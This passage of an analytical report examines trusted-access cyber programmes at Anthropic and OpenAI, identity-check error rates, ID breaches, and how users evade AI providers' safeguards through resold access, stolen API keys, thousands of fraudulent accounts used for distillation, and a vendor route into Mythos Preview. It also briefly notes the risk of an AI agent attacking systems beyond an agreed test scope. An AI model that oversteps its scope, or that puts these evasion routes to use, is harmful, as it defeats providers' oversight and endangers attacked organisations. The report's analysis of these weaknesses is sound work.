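Blue users therefore get looser safeguards on somewhat older models, but not on the newest general ones. Anthropic, by contrast, lets independent researchers with its Defense Access use the current Mythos models with some cyber blocks relaxed, although it reserves exploit development for the higher tiers. OpenAI is cautious about Astra because tests showed critical hacking abilities, which led it to delay the model's release in August.

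The strictest conditions apply to GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched on 5 November. An organisation needs Red approval, a separate approval for the model, and a verified security setup. Its API requests must come from IP addresses it has registered in advance. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company also trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training addresses the risk that an AI agent working for an honest tester attacks a system outside the agreed test, which identity checks cannot prevent.

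After approval, an administrator must still enable each Daybreak tier for particular people or projects, and users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex then turn it on when they need it. This is a sensible precaution because much of a security engineer's work needs no special access. OpenAI forbids approved users to resell Daybreak or pass it on to customers, but firms that want to build it into their own products or services can apply to a partner programme described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

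Neither company's programme guidance gives the number of applicants, approvals or removals. The only hints are that Anthropic attributes its slow Red Team reviews to high demand, and that OpenAI admits it removed access from some individual Blue accounts after correcting a fault in its verification process. OpenAI does not say how many accounts lost access or what the fault was. Approval and removal rates, combined with the number of approved users later caught misusing the model, would at least show how often reviewers trusted the wrong person. The rates alone would not show whether the checks work, because a low refusal rate could mean either that applicants were honest or that reviewers were careless.

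### Ordinary Claude accounts and biology

Anthropic also asks some ordinary Claude users for identification. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says a prompt may appear when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. Users supply a photo ID and sometimes a selfie, as individual applicants to the cyber programme do. Persona holds the images on Anthropic's behalf, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it will not use them to train models.

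Passing this check does not give a user access to any of the cyber tiers. The check mainly provides accountability, because a user Anthropic has banned will find it harder to return under an invented name. Only some users are checked, so most keep their privacy, but a malicious user whose behaviour never prompts a check may remain anonymous.

Trusted access is less developed in biology. The Cyber Verification Program changes only cyber safeguards, so even a tester with Specialized Access faces the same limits on biological research as any other customer. OpenAI announced a special access programme for life science research with GPT-5 in August 2025. It offered vetted institutions in fields such as biodefence a less restricted version of the model.

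A biology programme could use many of the same checks, such as confirming that an institution exists and naming the approved staff, but judging the work is harder. For a cyber test, Anthropic can ask for confirmation that a company has authorised the tester to attack its own server. A biology reviewer has to decide whether the research is worthwhile and whether the laboratory can contain it, because nobody can authorise a test of a dangerous virus on the public. A vetted microbiologist may also need DNA to act on the model's advice, which gives the DNA supplier another chance to stop a dangerous project. Cyber programmes often have no second check, because an attacker needs only a computer to use a working exploit.

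### The argument for giving defenders a head start

Both companies defend unequal access with the same argument. They expect models that can find and exploit flaws to be widely available soon, including to attackers. If defenders get such models first, they can repair the flaws before attackers learn to use them. Releasing a model to everyone at once would remove this head start, while withholding it entirely would leave defenders unprepared when a less careful company released something similar.

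The argument assumes that the lead is long enough to be useful. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI reported Astra's critical hacking abilities four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two companies use different scales, so the models may not have been equal, but the timing suggests that the lead over the nearest rival was short. OpenAI also restricted its model, so attackers did not immediately benefit.

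Defenders also have to repair flaws about as fast as the models find them. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found 5,500 more by October, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 of these have so far been rated critical or high severity. The partners' figure comes from a survey of only some of them, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

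The number of flaws discovered is a poor measure of safety, however, because a flaw remains usable until somebody writes a patch and the owners of affected machines install it. In June Anthropic already described verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck. Publishing a patch can even increase the danger for a time to organisations that are slow to install it, since it shows attackers where the weakness was. Six months after the launch, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It has since offered engineers to infrastructure operators and free scans to open-source projects. This is a reasonable response, because many of these defenders lack staff, and early access to a model is of little use to them if they have no time to act on what it finds.

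The argument also depends on the chosen users not misusing the model or letting anyone else in. With 200 organisations, each of which may have many staff, some failures are likely, though the caps and login rules reduce their number. A failure also does more damage than on an ordinary account, because approved accounts are exempt from most of the classifiers. OpenAI accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk, both from misuse and from the models' own behaviour, but considers wide access for defenders worth that risk.

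Trusted access also requires someone to choose which defenders get it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a source of competitive advantage in security, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were launch partners in Glasswing. A smaller competitor without access could lose customers to them even if its staff were just as good. The head start is easiest to justify for a water company checking its own systems, since the public benefits and no rival loses much.

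Since October, defenders have been able to apply to Anthropic for access to its Mythos models under published criteria. Anthropic still decides who gets access, but this is easier to accept than when it invited users privately. When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from business and government might be the ideal organization to run such projects in the medium term. That body could also hear appeals from refused applicants, a role that would be awkward for a company that might compete with them.

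### What governments require

The United States came close to requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, under a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and keep written procedures for checking them. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. In practice, a provider would have had to ask every customer to find out which ones were foreign.

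The proposal rested on President Trump's 2021 order about foreign hackers who rent American servers and on President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Biden left office in January 2025 without a final rule, and Trump revoked the AI order on his first day back, which removed the basis for the reporting duty but not for the identity checks. Even in full, the rule would have covered people who rent computers, perhaps to train their own model, and not the users whom trusted access programmes examine, such as someone who asks Claude for an exploit.

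In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both models offline to comply (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Neither an email address nor a payment card establishes a user's nationality, so keeping the models available under the order would have required much more extensive identity checks. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a national security review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

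China's regulations on synthetic media require providers, including those whose software generates text, to verify users' real identities. The regulations do not require providers to ask whether someone who wants an exploit is a professional security tester. Anthropic and OpenAI do ask this, but under their own rules, which they can change without a legislature's consent.

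## Errors in identity checks and their cost to legitimate users

Anthropic and OpenAI check a person's identity document before loosening the cyber safeguards on their account. Such a check can accept a false identity or refuse someone who has told the truth. In a US government test of five commercial products, even the best refused about one genuine person in ten.

### What a document and a selfie establish

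A remote identity check usually combines three tests. Software judges from photographs whether an identity document is genuine, compares the face on the document with a selfie, and runs a liveness check on the selfie. The face comparison relies on the document's photograph, so a good match means little if the document check is weak. Passing all three tests is evidence that the person at the camera is the person named on a genuine document.

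Identity checks don't show what a person wants the service for. A security tester who plans to rob a client may hold the same kind of passport as one who plans to help. A provider can check the name against a list of people it has banned, but that won't catch someone misusing a service for the first time. A verified identity is therefore weak evidence of good intent, and is mainly useful for holding the person accountable later.

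### Error rates in published tests

The US standards agency NIST sets limits on these errors in *Identity Proofing Requirements*, part of the digital identity guidelines that federal agencies must follow. A private AI company can choose a vendor that does not meet these limits. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set its own thresholds for the Remote Identity Validation Rally, a 2025 test of commercial systems. The table gives NIST's limits and the DHS results.

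| Test | NIST limit on wrong acceptances | NIST limit on wrong refusals | Systems that met DHS thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | 10% | 10% | 1 of 7 met those for both kinds of error |
| Face match | 0.01% | 1% | 10 of 16 met all of them |
| Liveness check | Under 7% | None stated | 4 of 18 met the one for wrong acceptances |

A product that just met NIST's limits for document and face checks would wrongly refuse nearly 11 percent of genuine applicants (1 − 0.90 × 0.99), if the two kinds of error were independent. That figure excludes anyone who failed the liveness check.

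Document checks did worst in the DHS test. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that the system that wrongly refused the fewest genuine documents, 0.6 percent, accepted 13.8 percent of fraudulent ones. Another system refused more than 97 percent of genuine documents and still accepted over 10 percent of fraudulent ones, so a stricter system is not necessarily more secure. The genuine documents came from only two states, Maryland and California, and a global AI company probably has a harder task because it has to recognise documents from most of the world.

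Face matching did much better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes a test with 1,632 volunteers and three phone models. Five of the 16 systems met DHS's stricter goals as well as its thresholds, but three others failed to match genuine users more than half the time. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, the median system made 11 times as many false matches when the two people were demographically similar. So a low error rate for randomly paired strangers can overstate the protection against an impostor who resembles the victim.

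Liveness checks can be active, requiring the user to do something such as turn their head, or passive, analysing only the picture. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of six active systems met the threshold for wrong acceptances, compared with one of 12 passive systems. That passive system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7 percent of attacks and refused fewer than 0.5 percent of genuine users. One active system accepted no attacks but refused about 6 percent of genuine users. An earlier NIST test of 82 passive algorithms also found that accuracy varied widely and that every algorithm made many errors on some kinds of attack (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*).

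In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) measured how often ordinary people get through the whole process, which tests of separate components do not show. They worked with the General Services Administration, which runs services for US agencies. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people photographed their identity cards and themselves with their own phones, once for each of five commercial products. The products wrongly refused 10.5, 14.3, 14.6, 15.8 and 53.1 percent of them.

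One product refused Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average. Another refused Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often. The results exclude people who gave up partway, which Fatima and colleagues note may make the products look better than they are. The study did not measure how much fraud the products stopped. It also did not name them, so its results can't be linked to Persona, the company that Anthropic and OpenAI use.

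A much smaller test had a better result. In the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report*, none of 148 volunteers failed the liveness check and the matching stage rejected 0.7 percent. With a sample that small, the true failure rate for liveness could be as high as 2 percent. The figures also cover only the selfie, whereas the American products had to assess a document too. Document photographs may explain much of the gap between the two studies, but Fatima and colleagues left the causes of the refusals for later work.

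### Synthetic media

The American refusal rates come from honest users. Someone dishonest may submit a synthetic face or document, and detectors for such images often do badly outside the laboratory. A common measure of a detector is its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine image, so guessing would score 50 percent. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made more than 500,000 high-quality fakes to imitate real conditions, and fewer than half of the detectors they tested scored above 60 percent. Sumsub, which hosts their code, sells identity checks and so benefits if customers distrust free detectors.

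Researchers without that interest have found similar weaknesses. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on political images and videos from social media. The best academic or government detector reached about 75 percent on images and 74 percent on videos. Paid tools generally did better but also struggled. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites another test on fakes from social media, in which no commercial system reached 90 percent accuracy.

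These figures are not a direct estimate of the share of impostors who would pass an identity check, because political videos differ from selfies and an identity service can also examine the user's device and connection. NIST requires providers to look for signs that the images did not come from a real camera and to analyse the images for forgery. It says that liveness checks make forged media harder to use but cannot stop every case.

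The mix of real and fake images in a test also affects the results. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 detectors on 100 difficult images, 79 of them fake. A detector that called every image fake would have been 79 percent accurate, so the researchers ranked detectors by a measure that gives such a detector zero. Applicants to a real service, by contrast, are presumably almost all genuine.

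### Why most refusals can be mistakes

Suppose that 100,000 people apply for a service, 100 of them are malicious, and an identity check stops 80 percent of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 2 percent of the rest. The check would stop 80 malicious applicants, admit the other 20, and refuse 1,998 legitimate ones. Under 4 percent of its refusals (80 out of 2,078) would be correct, because legitimate applicants far outnumber malicious ones.

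A provider that admitted everybody would be right 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for one that used the check. Accuracy is a poor way to judge the check, because admitting an attacker and refusing a student count as equally bad errors. A provider using the check refuses about 25 legitimate people for each malicious one it stops. That ratio might be reasonable for keeping exploit-writing tools from criminals and absurd for a service that helps people write letters.

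The example probably overstates the check's accuracy. At the 10.5 percent refusal rate of the best product in the American study, about 10,490 legitimate applicants would fail at the first attempt, and fewer than 1 percent of refusals would be correct. Refusing 80 percent of malicious applicants is also high for a check that does not measure intent, since some of them apply under their own names. A second attempt would let many honest people through, though perhaps not those with a worn licence or a poor camera. It would also let in more malicious people, 36 instead of 20 if the results of the two attempts were independent.

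A provider can change these figures by adding another check or by using the first one more selectively. The table compares four ways of doing so, with invented rates:

- A legitimacy check on everyone admitted stops half of the remaining malicious users and wrongly refuses 1 percent of legitimate ones.
- Monitoring catches 12 of the 20 malicious users and wrongly removes one legitimate user in a thousand.
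- Staff review every refusal, and reverse 90 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones.
- The provider checks only the 2,000 people who ask for a risky function, 90 of whom are malicious.

| Arrangement | Malicious users stopped | Malicious users who keep access | Legitimate users refused or removed | Share of refusals and removals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check alone | 80 | 20 | 1,998 | 3.8% |
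| With a legitimacy check | 90 | 10 | 2,977 | 2.9% |
| With monitoring | 92 | 8 | 2,096 | 4.2% |
| With staff review of refusals | 72 | 28 | 200 | 26% |
| Identity check for the risky function only | 72 | 18 | 38 | 65% |

The legitimacy check halves the number of malicious users who get in, but it refuses almost a thousand more honest people. Monitoring looks better on both counts, partly because this example assumes a very low rate of false alarms. It also acts late, so the 12 users it catches may already have done harm. Staff review admits most of the honest applicants who would otherwise be refused, but it also admits eight more malicious ones, and the 2,078 reviews have to be paid for.

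Checking only the risky function helps most because malicious people make up a larger share of those who ask for it. The other 10 malicious applicants remain on the ordinary service, where they can presumably do less damage. This works only if the provider has correctly identified which functions are risky.

The table leaves out people whom the check deters from applying. A fraudster who leaves on seeing a request for a passport is not among the 100,000 applicants, so the table does not count that person as stopped. It also omits honest people who do not want to upload a passport, so the 1,998 wrongful refusals understate the number of legitimate users lost. Without knowing how many people of each kind stay away, a provider cannot tell whether deterrence improves or worsens the balance between fraudsters stopped and legitimate users lost.

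The table also omits traceability. It counts all 20 malicious users who get in equally, but the police could find those who used their real names. If a malicious user used someone else's identity, the record would point to an innocent person. NIST therefore requires identity services to notify people at a confirmed address when someone verifies an identity in their name, and to explain how to dispute it.

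### Stored documents

Identity checks require a provider or its contractor to collect documents that criminals want to steal. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) reports that an attacker compromised 5CA, a company that handled some of the chat platform's customer support. Discord identified about 70,000 users whose government ID photos the attacker may have obtained. The attacker also reached names, email addresses, limited billing details and messages to support staff, and sought a ransom from Discord. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million ID photos. Some users may have sent several photos, but that would hardly explain so large a difference.

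5CA had the photos because it used them to review appeals about users' ages. Appeals are the usual remedy for wrongful refusals, but here they created the collection of photos that the attacker accessed. Anthropic also ties ID checks to appeals. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said the ID checks in the privacy policy Anthropic announced in June 2026 would apply to a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and would allow them to appeal.

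AI companies' main reply to the privacy objection is that a specialist holds the documents. Anthropic uses Persona, whose contract lets it use the images only for verification and to improve its fraud prevention. A breach of Anthropic's own servers would therefore not expose passports, but Discord also used an outside company, 5CA. Discord stressed that the incident "was not a breach of Discord", but it still affected people whose documents 5CA had held.

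A specialist identity-check company may protect documents better than a customer support contractor, but it holds them for many clients, so one breach could affect users of several services. SC Media reports that users have already criticized Persona's retention of data. Persona, like 5CA, had worked for Discord, and Fortune (2026) mentioned the 5CA breach when reporting on later scrutiny of Persona.

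Deleting identity documents quickly protects users better than having an outside company hold them, because an attacker cannot steal a document that no longer exists. The vendors in the American study had to delete all data within 24 hours of each check. NIST asks only for a public deletion process and a default retention period for biometric data. Anthropic says that it limits how long Persona keeps documents, but its help page does not give the period. Quick deletion makes it harder to investigate a fraudulent application months later, but a provider could delete the images and keep a record that the check took place, with the verified name.

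### Anonymity

Verified users lose some privacy even if nobody steals their identity documents. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and trouble at work, and some would not ask if the account carried their legal name. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026) quotes a ChatGPT user who asked how the new identity prompt differed from opening a bank account. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic checks every user, though the article argues that anonymous access to the best AI tools is over.

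Both companies have also responded by limiting checks to certain users or uses. OpenAI, for example, first uses a model to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. According to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, the model considers the age of the account, when the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. An adult wrongly classified as under 18 can remove the restrictions with a selfie, an ID or both. Most adults therefore keep their privacy, but those who are misclassified have to give up some of it to correct the error.

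A limited check may later expand. Wallstreetcn quotes Anthropic as saying that it may extend verification as AI agents take on more complex tasks. That is defensible, because an agent that can move money or change files creates more risk than one that only answers questions. But agents are becoming an ordinary way to use AI, so a check on all of them would eventually reach most users.

A credential that proves a single fact could preserve more anonymity. For example, a licensing office that already knows a person could sign a digital statement that the person is over 18, and a professional body could sign one that a security tester is certified. The provider would verify the signature without learning the person's name. OpenAI's age check partly works this way. Huxiu reports that OpenAI learns only that the user is an adult, although the user still has to show a document and their face to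 the company that runs the check.

The companies have not adopted the fuller version for cyber access, where they want to know who the user is. They also reject the documents best suited to it. Anthropic does not accept mobile driving licences or other digital IDs, and Wallstreetcn reports that OpenAI doesn't either when it verifies organisations that use its API.

The companies have a reason to want names, since police cannot identify a user from an anonymous credential. But a provider can keep out banned users without knowing who they are. The credential can produce the same code each time a person uses a particular service, and the provider can block that code. This would suit age limits and moderately risky functions. For a model that can attack a power grid, providers will probably keep asking for names.

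### People without the right papers

Some honest people cannot pass identity checks because they lack an accepted document. Anthropic, for example, does not accept temporary paper IDs, student cards or employee badges. NIST lists groups who may need help to prove their identity, including homeless people, disabled people, victims of identity theft and people displaced by disasters. An engineer who has fled a war may be well qualified to repair software but have no valid passport.

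NIST requires identity services to have a policy for applicants without enough evidence. It allows them to use a trusted referee, who is trained to assess unusual cases, or to accept a reference from someone who vouches for the applicant. These options admit people whom the software would refuse, but a referee can make mistakes or take a bribe, and NIST requires controls against staff collusion. Anthropic has a more modest version, in which users can retry with a better photograph or another ID and ask staff to review their case if they run out of attempts. Anthropic does not promise on its help page to accept other kinds of evidence.

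Other rules delay or exclude people with valid identity documents. OpenAI lets one ID verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Wallstreetcn. That makes it harder for one person to create many accounts, but it also delays a developer who runs two small companies. Independent researchers face a larger obstacle in the cyber programmes, where they may be unable to apply for the higher tiers even after proving their identity. The lower tiers admit individuals, but this only partly solves the problem.

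### Delay and data retention

Anthropic says its identity check usually takes less than five minutes. Most of the delay comes from legitimacy reviews. A consultant with a test booked for Monday may lose the job if the review takes weeks, and a hospital under attack cannot wait even two days. Organisations can avoid some of this delay by applying before they need access, but a small hospital may not know about the programme until something goes wrong.

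Approved users may also have to give up zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep a customer's requests and the answers to them. Security teams have good reason to want it, because their requests may describe unrepaired flaws, and a stored collection of these would be valuable to an attacker. Anthropic exempts some organisations from this requirement, which addresses the concern but gives up most of the benefit of monitoring. The exemption is easier to justify for an organisation that keeps its own logs and would investigate its own staff.

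### Who decides what is legitimate

A company that checks identity and purpose also decides whose purposes are acceptable. It may favour large firms, whose evidence is easy to confirm, over a lone researcher whose last report embarrassed it. A government can also use these checks to serve its own policies. Huxiu lists export controls among the pressures behind identity checks, because a provider that knows its users can exclude people by nationality. The American order of June 2026 required providers to exclude foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a foreign engineer could have lost access even after passing every check on identity and conduct.

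A company may also use what an identity check reveals to enforce its other rules, even against a user who passes. On its help page, Anthropic lists reasons it might ban an account after verification, including that the account was created from an unsupported location or that the user is under 18. Anthropic announces both rules in advance, and it could hardly ignore a document showing that a user is 15.

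The main reply to the objection about discretion is that people can appeal. Anthropic's Safeguards team reviews appeals from banned users, and refused applicants to its cyber programme can apply again. This helps when the company has misread a document or overlooked evidence, but it helps less when the applicant disagrees with the company about what counts as legitimate work, because the same company decides the appeal.

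An independent body like the one Anthropic has suggested for Glasswing could hear those disputes instead. NIST requires identity services to test whether their complaint procedures resolve complaints. If AI companies did the same and published how many refusals they reversed, outsiders could begin to estimate how many legitimate users the checks turn away.

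## Resold access, stolen credentials and new identities

A provider that has correctly verified an account holder still does not know who is sending requests through the account. If a thief copies a verified software company's API key, the thief's requests arrive under the company's name. The provider also does not know who is sending requests when a fraudster opens accounts under false identities, or when a reseller serves other people through its own account.

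| | Stolen credentials | Accounts under false identities | Resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person named in the provider's records | An innocent customer | Someone invented, or a real person who does not use the account | The reseller, at best |
| Effect of a stricter check at sign-up | None, since the victim would pass | Stops some of the accounts | May identify the reseller but not the customers |
| Effect of closing the account | Stops the thief but interrupts the victim's work | Costs the fraudster one account out of many | Cuts off every customer until the reseller opens another account |

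Large operations often combine resold access, stolen credentials and new identities. Anthropic reports that proxy services, which relay requests from users Anthropic does not serve, create thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and use API keys stolen from real companies.

The usual safety classifiers should still screen a request that a reseller forwards through an ordinary Claude account. The hidden user mainly avoids identity and location checks, along with much of the monitoring that depends on knowing who the user is.

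### Three weeks on a stolen key

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes several groups of extortionists whom the company suspects of belonging to a criminal collective called ShinyHunters. They broke into companies, stole data and threatened to publish it. During several of these intrusions they also took AI API keys. One attacker used a stolen key for roughly three weeks and in that time compromised a French retail chain, probed a blockchain-based identity platform and continued an attack on a non-profit.

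The stolen key presumably belonged to a genuine business, so the account's records would have led an investigator to a victim of the theft. But the provider might have noticed that the customer's requests had changed from ordinary business to breaking into a shop.

The three-week figure comes from a single case, but that was ample time for these attackers. Anthropic reports that they went from first access to bulk data theft within hours in one intrusion, and in another used a single stolen credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

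### Thousands of accounts for one customer

The largest published counts of false accounts come from a dispute over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the laboratories could not simply have opened accounts in their own names.

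Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report accuses seven laboratories and gives totals for five of them.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
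| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No total; some requests went through Alibaba's accounts |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, a volume that software could detect. Moonshot's total comes to about 46 per account per day if it was spread evenly across 5,380 accounts, and a programmer with a coding agent can easily make that many requests. To find such a network, a provider has to look for links between accounts that seem unremarkable individually.

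When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that the laboratories were buying access from the same suppliers. The shared accounts make it harder to assign the totals to each company. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions, but outsiders cannot inspect the records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

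In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). That total is about five times the earlier one, and the periods they cover partly overlap. Either the traffic grew very fast after the first count, or Anthropic had missed much of it.

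Some people used Claude without knowing it. Anthropic reports that Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance data about a tracked person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. An engineer at a Chinese state-owned company exposed internal code and working passwords. DeepSeek also relayed customers' requests, including some that contained live credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic could not check these customers' identities more strictly or warn them, because it had no relationship with them.

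DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not officially countered the February accusations by the following day, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce later responded to an American accusation that Moonshot had distilled US models to build Kimi K3, which it released in July. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* reports that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. The ministry responded before the September report, so its statement does not address the new account counts in that report.

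The White House also warned, in a memo of 23 April 2026, that Chinese entities were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" for distillation. Qian argues in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that the memo and Anthropic's February statement both misread the market by treating proxies as something a few laboratories had designed for themselves. She describes a much larger trade that serves professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Both descriptions can be true if the laboratories are the trade's biggest customers, and the accounts that Alibaba shared with its rivals are consistent with this.

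### Resellers and the people behind them

One Claude account that Anthropic investigated was a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used the account for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory. The classifiers allowed the work because it was explicitly about weakening a virus.

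The application may have been proper, but the account belonged to a reseller, and this message appeared among those from other customers. Even a careful check of the account holder's legitimacy would have assessed the reseller instead of the customer who sent the message.

Most hidden customers probably want nothing dangerous. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but it judged that some of the others had notable potential for harm. Resold access also enables fraud. A Chinese app studio that relied on resellers used Claude to pose as more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps and talk to at least 25,000 users in two weeks.

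Qian reports that Chinese resellers offer Claude for as little as 10 percent of the official price. They can charge so little partly by exploiting discounts and free credits, and perhaps by selling records of their customers' conversations, though she could not verify how common such sales are. According to Anthropic's September report, SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, used transcripts bought from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries between users and Claude. A customer who buys from a reseller to avoid showing Anthropic a passport may therefore give up more privacy than the check would have required.

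Few participants run the whole business. Some collect accounts, while others supply phone numbers or process payments. *Inside the Gray Market* adds identity brokers, who create fake credentials. According to Qian, closing one relay leaves its suppliers and customers in place, so a replacement can appear within hours. Her evidence comes from public material and informal conversations, so it is a better guide to how the market is organised than to its size.

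She also reports that agents recruit real people in lower-income countries to complete identity checks. The document is genuine and the face matches it, so the check can work as designed and still verify someone who will never use the account.

### Measurements from outside the companies

Academic studies of this market do not rely on providers' records, but they mostly count services rather than users. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) started from the published code behind conference papers and found 17 unofficial resellers used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the resellers, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

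The researchers then tested whether three of the resellers supplied the models they advertised. Their software compared answers with the known response patterns of different models, and 11 of 24 services failed. The method was right 96 percent of the time in a trial where the researchers knew which model was answering, so test errors are unlikely to explain all the failures. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent when the researchers used it directly and 37 percent through the resellers.

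The problem has continued with newer models. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and compared their answers with those from the official services. They found differences at seven of the ten relays that undercut official prices and at two of the ten that did not. The sample was small and not random, and altered instructions or settings could also cause a difference. The study did not examine whether any of the relays had the developers' permission.

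These results make it harder to estimate how much restricted capability leaks through resale, because some buyers who think they have got around a location block or an identity check have probably received a weaker model than they paid for. This is bad for a student, but it gives the public a little protection when the buyer is a criminal. That protection is unreliable, since 11 of the 20 relays Wu and colleagues tested showed no difference in the first round.

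*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a related practice, in which programmers repackage the free access that AI companies offer through websites and apps so that other software can use it. The paper identifies 513 open-source projects that do this with 64 services. Of the 62 services with available terms, 58 explicitly prohibit at least one of the practices involved, such as sharing accounts or redistributing access. Programmers created 93 percent of the projects in 2026, which suggests rapid growth, although a project can have one user or thousands. Interest was concentrated in ten projects, which had received 89 percent of all the stars (GitHub users' public bookmarks).

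The British government's National Cyber Security Centre has linked resold access to actual attacks. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. It attributed this to the wide availability of hacking frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency is a useful source because it does not sell a model and hears from victims as well as providers. But it groups resellers with open models, which need no account, so its statement does not show how many of the attackers had evaded a provider's checks.

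### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to avoid the problems of mass sign-up by limiting Claude Mythos Preview to chosen partners. According to Tech Brew (2026), an outside group obtained access on 7 April 2026, the day the company announced the arrangement. The group, which communicated through a private Discord channel, told Bloomberg about the access.

One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor, Fortune (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg. The group had reportedly used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users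 gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

The vetting of partners may have worked as intended, since none of the reports accuses them of letting the group in. The weakness was a supplier that had access for its own work but had not gone through the selection process. A short list of approved customers that leaves out contractors does not show everyone who can reach a model.

The group's reported restraint was fortunate, and the public account of it rests largely on what its members told a journalist. That restraint is also a reason for caution about Anthropic's reassuring statement in its September report that none of its misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos models, apart from one distillation case. The report presents selected cases of malicious activity, so it would not include people who used a restricted model without permission but did nothing malicious with it, or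 people Anthropic failed to notice.

### Countermeasures and the evidence for them

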